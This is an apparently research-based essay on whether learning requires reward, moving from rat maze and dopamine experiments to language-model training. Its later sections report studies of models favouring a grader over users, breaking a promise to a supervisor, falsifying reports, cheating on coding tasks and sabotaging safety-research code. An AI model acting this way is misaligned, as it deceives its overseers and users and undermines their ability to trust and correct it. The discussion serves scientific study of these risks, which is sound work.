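The imaginary rat is a simplified version of real ones. In the 1920s many psychologists thought that learning consisted of strengthening links between stimuli and responses. According to the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, their favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sensations to outgoing movements. In the usual version of this view, reward strengthened the links, so a rat that got no reward in a maze should have learned nothing useful about it.

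Hugh Blodgett tested this in 1929 by running hungry rats once a day through a maze with six junctions. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer errors. A second group was fed later, in the home cage, and improved only slightly over six days. These rats found food in the maze on the seventh day, and the next day their errors fell almost to the first group's level. A third group first found food on the third day and improved just as suddenly.

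In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated an earlier maze experiment, using a maze with 14 junctions. One group of rats found no food until the 11th day. According to *Tell me why*, a paper on memory for events, this group caught up with the rats that had found food from the start and then ran the maze even faster. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned their way around before food gave them a reason to show it.

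The simplest TD learner couldn't match the rats, which needed about one run with food. Its first run with food raises the value of only the last junction. The second run raises the value of the junction before that, and so on, so value doesn't reach the first of the 14 junctions until the 14th run. Some versions of TD keep a fading record of recent steps and can credit a whole route after a single reward, but they would also credit the wrong turns the rat had made on the way to the food that day. A rat that had already learned a map of the maze would only have to add the food to it.

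One reasonable objection is that the unfed rats got another kind of reward. The experimenters took them out of the maze when they reached the end, and *Tell me why* describes getting out as a small reward. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. He says that errors persist in them, including the claims that these experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement and that behavioural theories can't explain the results.

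Clark Hull, a leading stimulus–response theorist, eventually proposed that incentive multiplies habit. Suppose the small reward of leaving the maze has built a habit of strength 0.6 for the right path, and the incentive to hurry is only 0.1. The tendency to take the path is then 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If food raises the incentive to 1, the tendency jumps to 0.6, although the rat has learned nothing new about the route. This explains the sudden improvement, but it also means that the size of the reward affects how well the rat performs and has little to do with how much it learns.

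Tolman went further and argued that rats have something like a map in their heads. His best-known evidence was a separate experiment, the sunburst maze, in which rats trained on a roundabout route seemed to pick a direct path to the food when offered a fan of new ones. In their meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves report that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for such shortcuts. Latent learning doesn't depend on this result, because a rat could store which path follows which without being able to work out a path it has never taken.

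### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Blodgett's unfed rats still had dopamine, so their behaviour doesn't show what a brain can learn without it. Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington bred mice that can't make dopamine in the brain. The mice have less than 1% of the normal amount, hardly move, and starve even with tasty food always available. Daily injections of L-dopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, keep them alive and let them move and eat for a few hours at a time.

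*Dopamine, behavior, and addiction* treats these mice as the main evidence that dopamine is necessary for learning from reward, since they never learn to seek food. But an animal might starve because it doesn't learn where food is, or because it doesn't bother to get food it knows about. To tell these explanations apart, Palmiter's group gave some of the mice caffeine, which makes them move and eat without restoring dopamine.

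The results depend on the task. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, who put mice without dopamine in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. On caffeine, the mice chose arms at random, though they ate the food whenever they found it. When the researchers then gave them L-dopa, the mice preferred the correct arm on the first day. They must have learned where the food was while they had no dopamine, though, like Tolman's rats, they had not shown it in their behaviour.

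In the 2006 experiment, all the mice first learned, while on L-dopa, that pressing either of two levers produced a food pellet. Then only one lever worked, and lights blinked above it. Five mice practised on L-dopa and five on caffeine, for 20 minutes a day over 12 days. Only the L-dopa mice came to prefer the working lever. When the caffeine mice then got L-dopa as well, they didn't choose correctly from the start, unlike the maze mice. They learned the task over the following days, somewhat faster than the first group had, so they may have learned something during the caffeine sessions.

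Robinson and colleagues suggest that the caffeine mice may have failed partly because they were slow to collect their pellets. After pressing the lever, they wandered around the chamber before coming across the food, perhaps too late to connect it with the press. The researchers also used a virus to restore dopamine in other mice of this kind, mainly in the pathway to the dorsal striatum. These mice learned the lever task as well as normal mice and worked just as hard for food. Choosing an action because it brings reward therefore seems to need dopamine in the striatum, but learning where food is may not.

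Some neuroscientists conclude that dopamine mainly creates motivation. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's incentive salience hypothesis is that dopamine makes a cue attractive, so that the animal wants the reward associated with it, but that dopamine isn't needed to learn what the cue predicts. They found that rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the striatum still reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes and could still learn to like a taste less after a bad experience with it.

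Removing all dopamine is a crude test, though, because it removes the background level along with the bursts. Schultz's 2013 review, *Updating dopamine reward signals*, describes mice that lack the receptors their dopamine cells need to produce bursts. These mice are poor at learning mazes, lever tasks and associations between a place and a reward, and according to the review this is separable from any problem with performing the tasks. This is better evidence for a teaching role, but it doesn't fit easily with another of Palmiter's results, that mice with no dopamine can learn to prefer a place where they had morphine. Morphine may act through a different route, or a brain that has never had dopamine may learn to do without it.

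The morphine result is also an example of learning from reward without dopamine. In sensory preconditioning, dopamine seems to help animals learn about neutral events without any reward. So we can't estimate how much learning needs reward just by estimating how much needs dopamine.

### What exposure does to the visual cortex

If some of the brain's learning is not driven by reward, most of it is probably in the cortex, as Doya and Byrnes both suppose. Researchers have known for decades that cells in the sensory cortex change as an animal learns a task, and they usually attributed the changes to learning the task. But an animal learning to tell two pictures apart also sees them thousands of times, and that exposure alone could cause the changes. To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs animals that see the same pictures without being rewarded.

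*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) compared mice that were rewarded with water to mice that saw the same images without reward. Both groups ran on a ball through two virtual corridors, one with walls showing parts of a photograph of leaves and the other parts of a photograph of circles. The first group was thirsty and could get water in one of the corridors, after a sound that came at a random point. After about two weeks, these mice licked in that corridor before the water came, and much less in the other. The second group ran through the same corridors for about as long, but was not thirsty and got no water. A third group saw only striped walls, to control for the effects of running in a virtual corridor.

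The researchers recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 nerve cells at once, across most of the visual cortex, before and after training. For each cell they calculated how well its activity distinguished the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁/2 + σ₂/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the cell's average activity in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much that activity varies. If a cell averages 6 among the leaves and 3 among the circles, and σ₁ and σ₂ are both 4, then d′ = (6 − 3)/4 = 0.75. The researchers counted a cell as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 or at most −0.3.

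After training, many more cells were selective in a group of areas towards the middle of the brain, beyond the primary visual cortex. This increase occurred in the task mice and in the mice that had only seen the images, but not in those that saw stripes. In the task mice, it occurred both among cells that preferred the rewarded corridor and among cells that preferred the unrewarded one.

The exposed mice also matched the task mice on subtler measures. The researchers introduced a second crop of the leaf photograph, which never came with water. The task mice at first licked as they did for the original, and took about a week to stop. Over that week, the brain activity produced by the new crop became more distinct from that produced by the old one. The same happened in the exposed mice, although the difference between the leaf pictures had never affected whether they got water.

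Reward was necessary for the new selectivity in only one of the four parts of the visual cortex that Zhong and colleagues compared, the areas towards the front. Some cells there became active as the mouse ran down the rewarded corridor and inactive when the water arrived, but only in the task mice. Their activity began to rise seconds before the first lick, and with the second leaf picture it was higher on runs when the mouse licked than on runs when it didn't. This looks like a prediction of reward, similar to the learned value in a TD model.

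They also tested whether exposure helped mice learn. Eleven new mice spent ten days in the corridors without reward, seven spent ten days with striped walls, and five had neither. All then trained on the task for five days. The mice that had already seen the pictures could tell the two corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for water, and the others could not. By the fifth day all three groups were good at the task, so exposure made learning faster but made little difference to final performance on a task this easy.

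*Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* reports a similar result for hearing. Mice learned to sort sounds into two categories faster if they had also heard the sounds passively, either before training or between training sessions. In neural network simulations of the experiment, the networks that used the passive periods for unsupervised learning best reproduced the mice's behaviour.

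The Janelia study is the best evidence so far that the cortex learns a good deal without reward. But it counted cells that changed their responses, and didn't measure the connections or how much information the mice gained. It also didn't show that the changes in the middle areas caused the faster learning, which would require preventing those changes. The mice weren't thirsty, but nobody measured or blocked their dopamine, so the experiment rules out water as the cause but not every internal reward signal. In Janelia's announcement, Marius Pachitariu, one of the senior researchers, said only that algorithms that learn without reward need study "if that's the main way by which the brain learns".

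### Networks that resemble the cortex

Comparisons between brains and artificial networks provide another kind of evidence. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then fit a weighted sum of the network's units to predict each nerve cell's response. They test the predictions on pictures left out of the fitting. If the same network predicts the cells better when trained one way than another, that is some reason to think the brain learned in a way similar to the better one.

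For mice, the comparison favours self-supervised learning. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that networks trained with contrastive objectives matched the mouse's visual cortex much better than networks trained on labelled pictures. A contrastive network learns to give similar responses to two altered versions of one picture and different responses to different pictures, so it needs no labels or reward. The contrastive networks also transferred better to new tasks, including finding rewards in a simulated environment, which would suit an animal that can't know in advance what it will need to see.

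Earlier research in primates had found that supervised and self-supervised networks did about equally well. A monkey is unlikely to receive millions of labelled pictures, so the tie usually counts in favour of self-supervised learning, which doesn't need labels. But it also shows that two very different ways of learning can lead to responses that this test can't distinguish.

In a 2021 study, researchers at MIT compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to sentences. In some datasets, the best models predicted nearly all the activity that any model could have predicted. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, but skill at other language tasks showed no such relationship. Later researchers found that simple features, such as sentence length and a word's position in the sentence, account for much of the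 fit on one of the main datasets.

There are fewer comparisons with networks trained by reward. In one, researchers at Caltech scanned people playing Atari games and found that the inner layers of a DQN trained on the same games predicted activity in visual and parietal areas that help guide action. So reward-trained networks also resemble parts of the brain. They may best predict activity in areas that help decide what to do, while self-supervised networks may best predict it in areas that recognize what is there, but testing this would require comparing both kinds of network on the same people and tasks.

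The fitting step is one reason a good match proves less than it seems to. Suppose a nerve cell's response is 2A + B, where A and B are two features of a picture. One network has one unit for A and one for B. Another has one unit for A + B and one for A − B. The first network predicts the cell's response with weights of 2 and 1, and the second does so with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, because 1.5(A + B) + 0.5(A − B) = 2A + B. Both predictions are perfect, although the networks represent the picture differently.

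The match also depends on things other than how the network learned. For the mouse, a fairly shallow network with blurry input fitted best, however it was trained. Comparing finished networks with adult brains also reveals little about how either one learned. Nearly all these networks learn by backpropagation, which the brain may not use. Zhong and colleagues watched cells change as the animal learned, which is more informative about how the brain learns.

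Theorists are trying to work out how cortical tissue could learn by prediction. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* (2025) proposes that the upper layers of the cortex use slightly older input, together with signals from higher areas, to predict what is about to arrive. The deeper layers receive the actual input by a more direct route, and the prediction is compared with it. Because the error is available locally, the cortex could learn without a reward or a correction sent back from a distant decision area. This makes learning by prediction more plausible, but the theory was designed to fit what was already known about the layers.

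### Where reward reaches into the cortex

Dopamine reaches brain areas that people who argue for prediction tend to treat as free of it. Dopamine cells send fibres to the frontal cortex, where Wang and colleagues think dopamine trains a fast learning system, and to the hippocampus, which probably stores much of what a rat knows about a maze. *Optogenetic activation of the ventral tegmental area-hippocampal pathway facilitates rapid adaptation* reports that stimulating the fibres to the hippocampus helped mice adjust quickly when the location of a reward changed. This is a kind of map learning, but the mice had to learn where the reward was, and they might have learned the layout of the maze without such help.

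The best-known case in the sensory cortex is an experiment on hearing in rats. Each part of a rat's primary auditory cortex responds best to a certain pitch. Researchers in San Francisco played a 9-kilohertz tone to seven rats and stimulated the ventral tegmental area half a second to a second later, in daily two-hour sessions for 20 days. The share of the primary auditory cortex that responded best to pitches near 9 kilohertz grew from about 23% to 33%, and the shares for neighbouring pitches shrank. Four rats that received only the tone and two that received only the stimulation showed no such change. Drugs that block dopamine receptors prevented the change in three others.

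The order of events also mattered. When a 4-kilohertz tone came before the stimulation and a 9-kilohertz tone came after it, the area for 4 kilohertz grew and the area for 9 kilohertz shrank. Dopamine therefore favoured the sound that predicted it over the sound that followed, rather than simply making the cortex more changeable. A TD learner does something close to this with a light that comes before juice.

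*Ventral tegmental area activation promotes firing precision and strength through circuit inhibition* cites other studies that suggest reward plays a role in learning. Reward signals seem to select which changes take place in the visual cortex, and people or animals can learn about a stimulus paired with reward even when they aren't attending to it. Telling sequences of sounds apart also seems to require dopamine.

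These findings seem to contradict those of Zhong and colleagues, whose mice learned from exposure alone. But in their experiment, the number of selective cells in the primary visual cortex hardly changed, whether or not the mice got water. The changes without reward were in higher visual areas and involved natural textures, while those in the auditory cortex were mostly in the primary area and involved a pure tone. Primary areas may well be stable in adults unless something important happens, while higher areas keep adjusting to whatever the animal sees. Nobody has tested this by running both experiments in the same animals.

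It is also unclear how directly dopamine acts. *Optogenetic stimulation of the VTA modulates a frequency-specific gain of thalamocortical inputs* notes that fibres from the ventral tegmental area to the sensory cortex have been much harder to identify than those to the striatum and frontal cortex. The stimulation may work partly through other cell groups that release other chemicals. According to *β‐adrenergic modulation of discrimination learning and memory in the auditory cortex*, noradrenaline, acetylcholine and serotonin also affect how the auditory cortex reorganises. These chemicals respond to things like surprise and alertness, so a cortex that needs one of them to change is not necessarily learning from reward.

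Reward probably has its largest effect by influencing what an animal does, and so what it learns from. A hungry animal goes where food might be, looks closely at what it might eat and repeats what nearly worked. Each time a young songbird practises, the rest of its brain gets more to learn from. If a mouse could choose between the two corridors and spent 80% of its time in the one with water, it would see those walls four times as often as the others, and a cortex that learned only by prediction would still learn far more about them.

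Zhong and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude this effect. The mice couldn't choose the order of the corridors, which moved at a fixed speed whenever a mouse ran fast enough, so that all the mice would see much the same things. This was the right way to test whether reward changes the cortex directly, but it means the experiment can't show how much reward contributes to learning in an animal that is free to decide where to go.

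### Could prediction itself serve reward?

Supporters of the sufficiency claim can accept all the evidence for learning without food or water. A rat that knows a maze will get to the food sooner if any ever appears, so learning the maze serves reward in the long run. Silver and his co-authors say much the same about the squirrel's abilities. This is probably right as an account of why animals have brains that predict, and Friston's theory shows that reward can be written as a kind of prediction. But no experiment on a living animal could refute the supporters' argument, because any useful ability would fit it. The argument also doesn't explain what changes the connections between neurons, which an engineer would want to know before deciding how to train a machine.

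A stronger reply is that the brain rewards learning itself. Sutton thinks people value understanding the world, and rats explore mazes even when there is no food. Some dopamine cells respond to anything new. If novelty is rewarding, then Blodgett's unfed rats and the mice in the unrewarded corridors got a reward on every run, and their learning was reward-driven after all.

The corridors would be a good place to test this version. One group of mice would run through them for ten days with normal dopamine, as before. In a second group, the experimenters would silence the dopamine cells during every run. In a third, they would silence the natural bursts but produce the same number of artificial ones at random times. The walls would have to move past at the same speed whether or not the mouse ran, since mice with little dopamine tend to sit still and would otherwise see less.

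| What might be true | Normal dopamine | Dopamine cells silenced | Bursts at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cortex learns by prediction and needs no dopamine | Full learning | Full learning | Full learning |
| Dopamine permits learning but doesn't direct it | Full learning | Little learning | Full learning |
| Dopamine bursts direct the learning, as a reward for novelty would | Full learning | Little learning | Little learning |

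The last result would not settle whether dopamine acts as reward, because dopamine might signal errors in predicting neutral events without rewarding anything, as some experiments on sensory preconditioning suggest. The experimenters could test this by letting the mice choose between corridors afterwards. If dopamine bursts act as reward, the mice should prefer a picture that regularly came just before them. If the bursts only help the mice learn which events follow which, the mice should know more about that picture without preferring it.

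The existing evidence suggests that different kinds of learning would give different results. Mice without dopamine remembered which arm had food, which supports the first row, at least for learning about places. Rats failed to link two neutral cues when researchers silenced their dopamine cells, which supports one of the other two rows. For textures in the visual cortex, the first row seems the best guess, since exposure sharpened the responses to both corridors alike and water added little. That guess would be wrong if novelty bursts had caused the sharpening in all the mice.

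## Do learners trained by reward come to want it?

Turner's test for a reward optimiser is a choice between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward. Researchers have given rats something like this choice since 1954, and people face it whenever someone offers them a drug. In 2026 researchers found a way to test a language model with a version of it.

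### Rats at the lever

At McGill University, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that delivered a brief pulse of current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front half of the brain, spent most of their time pressing the lever. One pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the experimenters switched off the current, the rats soon stopped.

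In a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, rats had one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation to the point of starvation. But when Valenstein and Beer gave rats constant access to both, the animals ate enough to maintain their weight.

The starving rats are a poor model of an agent that plans to get as much reward as possible. Suppose a daily hour of stimulation is worth 10, an hour split between food and stimulation is worth 6, and a rat that doesn't eat dies after ten days. Stimulation alone earns the rat 100 before it dies. Splitting the hour earns it 600 in the first hundred days, and it can still earn more. An agent like Cohen's would eat. These rats behaved more like learners that take whichever action has the higher stored value at that moment.

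The current in the early lever-pressing experiments mostly excites other nerve fibres, which then excite dopamine cells, so those experiments were only indirect evidence about dopamine. Optogenetic experiments have since shown directly that rats and mice will press a lever that makes only their dopamine cells fire. Pleasure now seems a less likely explanation for the pressing. Berridge and Valenstein found in 1991 that stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat more without making them show more signs of liking the taste.

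Animals also differ in how much punishment they will accept for a reward. In 2018, Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues in Geneva let mice switch on their own dopamine cells, then added electric shocks to the feet. About 60% of the mice kept going despite the shocks, and the rest mostly stopped.

Turner's and Cohen's accounts of what reward does to values both predict that a rat will press the lever again, Turner's because the stimulation strengthened the pressing and Cohen's because the rat has learned where reward comes from. The accounts disagree about a learner that knows about a source of reward but has never received any reward from it. Experiments on rats can't test that case, because nobody can tell a rat what the electrode does before stimulating it.

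### Drugs, and the people who refuse them

People do know about such sources, and most of them refuse heroin. Of those who try a drug, only some become dependent on it. Two large American surveys produced these estimates of the share of users who do:

| Drug | Anthony and colleagues, 1994 | Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | Not estimated |
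| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The later study estimated the chance over a whole lifetime, which is one reason its figures are mostly higher. People who try heroin aren't typical, so the rate might be different if everyone tried it. Still, a strong artificial reward usually doesn't take over the life of a person exposed to it, though tobacco may be an exception.

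Dependence also varies with circumstances. About a fifth of the American soldiers whom Lee Robins studied had been addicted to opiates in Vietnam, but only about 5% of those became addicted again in their first year at home. When Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, 94% preferred the sweet water.

David Redish used TD learning in 2004 to explain why some people do get caught. An ordinary reward stops producing errors once the learner expects it. Redish supposed that a drug like cocaine, which raises dopamine directly, adds an amount D to the error that no prediction can cancel:

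δ = max(r + γV(next state) − V(current state) + D, D)

Suppose D is 1, there is no other reward, and the learning rate is 0.5. The error is 1 at every dose, so the value of taking the drug rises by 0.5 each time and reaches 10 after 20 doses. The value of juice worth 1 would never rise above 1. The theory also predicts that cocaine should prevent blocking, because every dose produces an error that lets the animal learn about a new cue. Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found ordinary blocking, so at least the simple version of the theory is wrong.

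Addiction fits Turner's account as well as Cohen's, since Turner expects a robot that has pressed its own reward button to become keener on pressing it. People's refusal to try heroin counts against the idea that knowing about a source of reward is enough to make a learner pursue it. But a learner that wanted only reward might also refuse if it looked far enough ahead. If the first dose gives a reward of 10 and the addiction then reduces reward by 1 a day for a year, the net effect is −355.

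A better test would offer reward with no later harm. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. When Dan Weijers asked people about it, 84% thought it better not to connect. Felipe De Brigard instead asked people to imagine that they had always been in such a machine and could now leave. Nearly half wanted to stay. These answers suggest that people are attached to the life they have, which fits learned values better than a fixed desire for pleasant experience. But the machine was imaginary, and pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal.

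Neither account explains the behavior of a woman whom Russell Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode to treat her chronic pain, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. She would not have asked for limits if she had wanted only reward, but her older values no longer controlled her behavior either, since she demanded the device back.

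### Testing a language model

A grader is the person or program that scores a language model's output during training. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same way as one that tries to help.

The text that models write while reasoning gives some hints. In one test, a user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) chose this example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* because it was striking. They also found that, on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and acted to suit the grader in 39 to 42%. The written reasoning is an unreliable measure, though, because a model can act on a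 belief about its grader without writing it down.

The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One set described OpenAI's grader as rewarding double quotation marks in code and users as preferring single ones. The other set reversed these preferences. They trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy uses double marks 70% of the time and the second 30%, the 40-point difference measures how much the model's choices favour the grader's preference over the users'.

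The researchers kept any description of how AI models respond to graders out of the documents, so that the copies would have nothing to imitate. They gave the grader and the users opposite preferences because, in early trials with only one preference, a model would infer that everyone else shared it. A model that wrote code to suit the grader might then have been trying to please its users.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the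 grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes changes in a model's score more trustworthy than the score itself.

The main experiment measured such changes. The researchers took four checkpoints (saved versions) from a stretch of o3's RL that targeted capability and included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each and tested them on 14 sets of tasks. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law, while the model's preferences among those three changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

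Quotation marks don't matter much, so Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
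|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did after learning from them that the grader rewarded finishing. It kept its word most of the time only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

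This is better evidence of reward-seeking than anything from rats, because the model's behaviour changed to match a new belief about reward before any reward had arrived. The researchers count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, so the experiment doesn't show that o3 wanted approval in the way an addict wants a drug. The experiment also used checkpoints without safety training, and the public version of o3 had more training.

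The result may not be general. During a training course, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. RL does seem to have taught Olmo something about tests. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, compare two versions that differ only in about three more weeks of RL, and the later one mentions roughly twice as often that it may be in a test. But a model can recognise a test without caring about its score. Olmo may have had too little RL to become a reward-seeker, or its training tasks may have differed in some way that matters.

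### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) describes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a mathematical toy model to explore one such pressure. The hypothesis is that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

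One reason to expect this follows from how GRPO works. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch strengthens a behaviour in proportion to how often it appears, multiplied by its average score. Suppose a model solves each kind of task with a habit specific to that task in 20% of its attempts, and by working out what the grader wants in 1%. Both earn the same reward. The table shows what happens in a batch of 1,000 attempts:

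| Kinds of task in the batch | Uses of each task's own habit | Uses of grader reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 |

With more than 20 kinds of task, grader reasoning gains strength faster than any single habit. If only 0.1% of attempts had used it to begin with, the threshold would be 200. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be before that reasoning wins out. Cotra relied on the same advantage of a general routine in her argument about Alex, but didn't estimate how common the routine would have to be beforehand.

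The calculation leaves out models that simply try to do what the user asked. They also use one routine for every task, and that routine probably starts out far more common than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as only one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally. So varied training is a reason to expect general motives, but reward-seeking has an advantage over helpfulness only when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

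Training can also spread traits that it doesn't reward. Suppose a model writes ten answers, of which five are right. Four of the right answers are polite, and so are two of the wrong ones. If training kept only the right answers, the share of polite ones would rise from 60% to 80%. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the same 20-point increase as the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success: 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, and the equation's predictions closely matched the rise and fall of such traits. If no answers showed a trait, it couldn't spread.

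How often a model shows a behaviour before RL therefore matters a great deal. In the Beam report's equation, the log-odds of a behaviour rise at a rate proportional to its reward advantage times π(1 − π), where π is the share of attempts that show it. The log-odds of a behaviour at 10% therefore rise about nine times as fast as those of one at 1% with the same advantage. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as the rich getting richer. The Beam report found that a model's behaviour before RL predicted its behaviour afterwards, but that RL could still make some behaviours far more or less common.

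### What models learn from cheating

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, also called specification gaming, from reward-seeking. The racing boat that went in circles collecting points was hacking its reward but not seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

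Learning to cheat and seeking reward do seem to be connected. Højmark and colleagues ran their test on versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On one feature of coding style, the gpt-oss cheater shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The Kimi cheater shifted by 15, compared with 2 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, adds that this matched Redwood's judgement of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

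In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks could also develop worse behavior. They gave a pretrained model general knowledge of how to cheat, then trained it by RL on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also cooperated with malicious requests, wrote about hiding its goals, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. After ordinary safety training in conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

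A desire for reward doesn't explain this wider misbehaviour well, because none of it earned any reward. Cheating more probably strengthened a general disposition to break rules, which the model had picked up from human writing. MacDiarmid and colleagues supported this interpretation by adding a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. It learned different things from much the same behaviour and reward, which fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action.

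Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that the added line might instead reinforce reward-seeking and tie it to the kind of environment where the line appears. Researchers can't yet predict which of the two effects the line will have.

Other groups have found the cheating easier to reproduce than the wider misbehaviour. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four deliberately flawed environments often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's study on open models and got consistent cheating but, judging by the title of its report, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, only some misalignment. Another replication is titled *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Anthropic's severe result may depend on what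 a model knew about cheating before RL began.

### From brains to language models and back

Brains keep learning throughout life, so a person who tries heroin can come to crave it. Developers mostly stop changing a language model's weights before they release it. After that, nothing a user does can addict it in the same sense, because approval in a conversation doesn't change the weights. Addiction is therefore a better comparison for what might happen during training than for what happens in use. Refusing heroin is a poor comparison for both. People protect their values partly by staying away from the drug, while a model in training can't decline the next batch of tasks. It could avoid trying certain actions, but the developers choose what it practises and how they score it.

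An animal's rewards are innate, so juice rewards a thirsty monkey whatever the monkey believes about it. A model has to guess what its outside grader rewards, and it can guess wrong. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Cotra's comparison with students therefore probably fits a model better than Cohen's comparison with addicts.

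If Berridge and Robinson are right, dopamine makes an animal want a thing at that moment, as well as changing what the animal learns. The reward in GRPO or PPO only changes the weights, and the model usually doesn't receive it as an input. So a rat's frantic pressing may partly reflect an immediate effect of dopamine that has no counterpart in a language model.

People are weak evidence that reward-seeking won't develop in language models, because a model, unlike a child, has trained on text about graders before one scores it. A learner also needs some reason to track reward. Suppose a simple network learns to pull the left of two levers because that lever gives reward. If the experimenter moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training changes its weights. But a recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, and trains while the reward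 keeps moving, can learn to switch levers with its weights fixed, much as Wang and colleagues' network did on Harlow's task. Training only strengthens successful actions in both cases, yet the second network adjusts its behaviour to get reward. A language model that trains under many different graders, with clues about them in its prompts, is more like the second network.

A brain's stored values can outlast a change in the reward. In an experiment Christopher Adams reported in 1982, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, which he then made unappealing by pairing them with illness. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. Long training had produced a habit that no longer depended on wanting the pellets. According to Byrnes, the low value people assign to drugs they have never tried persists in a similar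 way.

After more RL, the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour depended more on what it currently believed the grader would reward, the opposite of what happened in the rats with long training. One would expect this from a learner that plans around reward, and it weakens the suggestion that long training turns reward-trained behaviour into fixed habits that no longer depend on reward. But Højmark and colleagues had to train the new belief into the model, and nobody knows how a model would respond if it discovered during use that it was not being graded.

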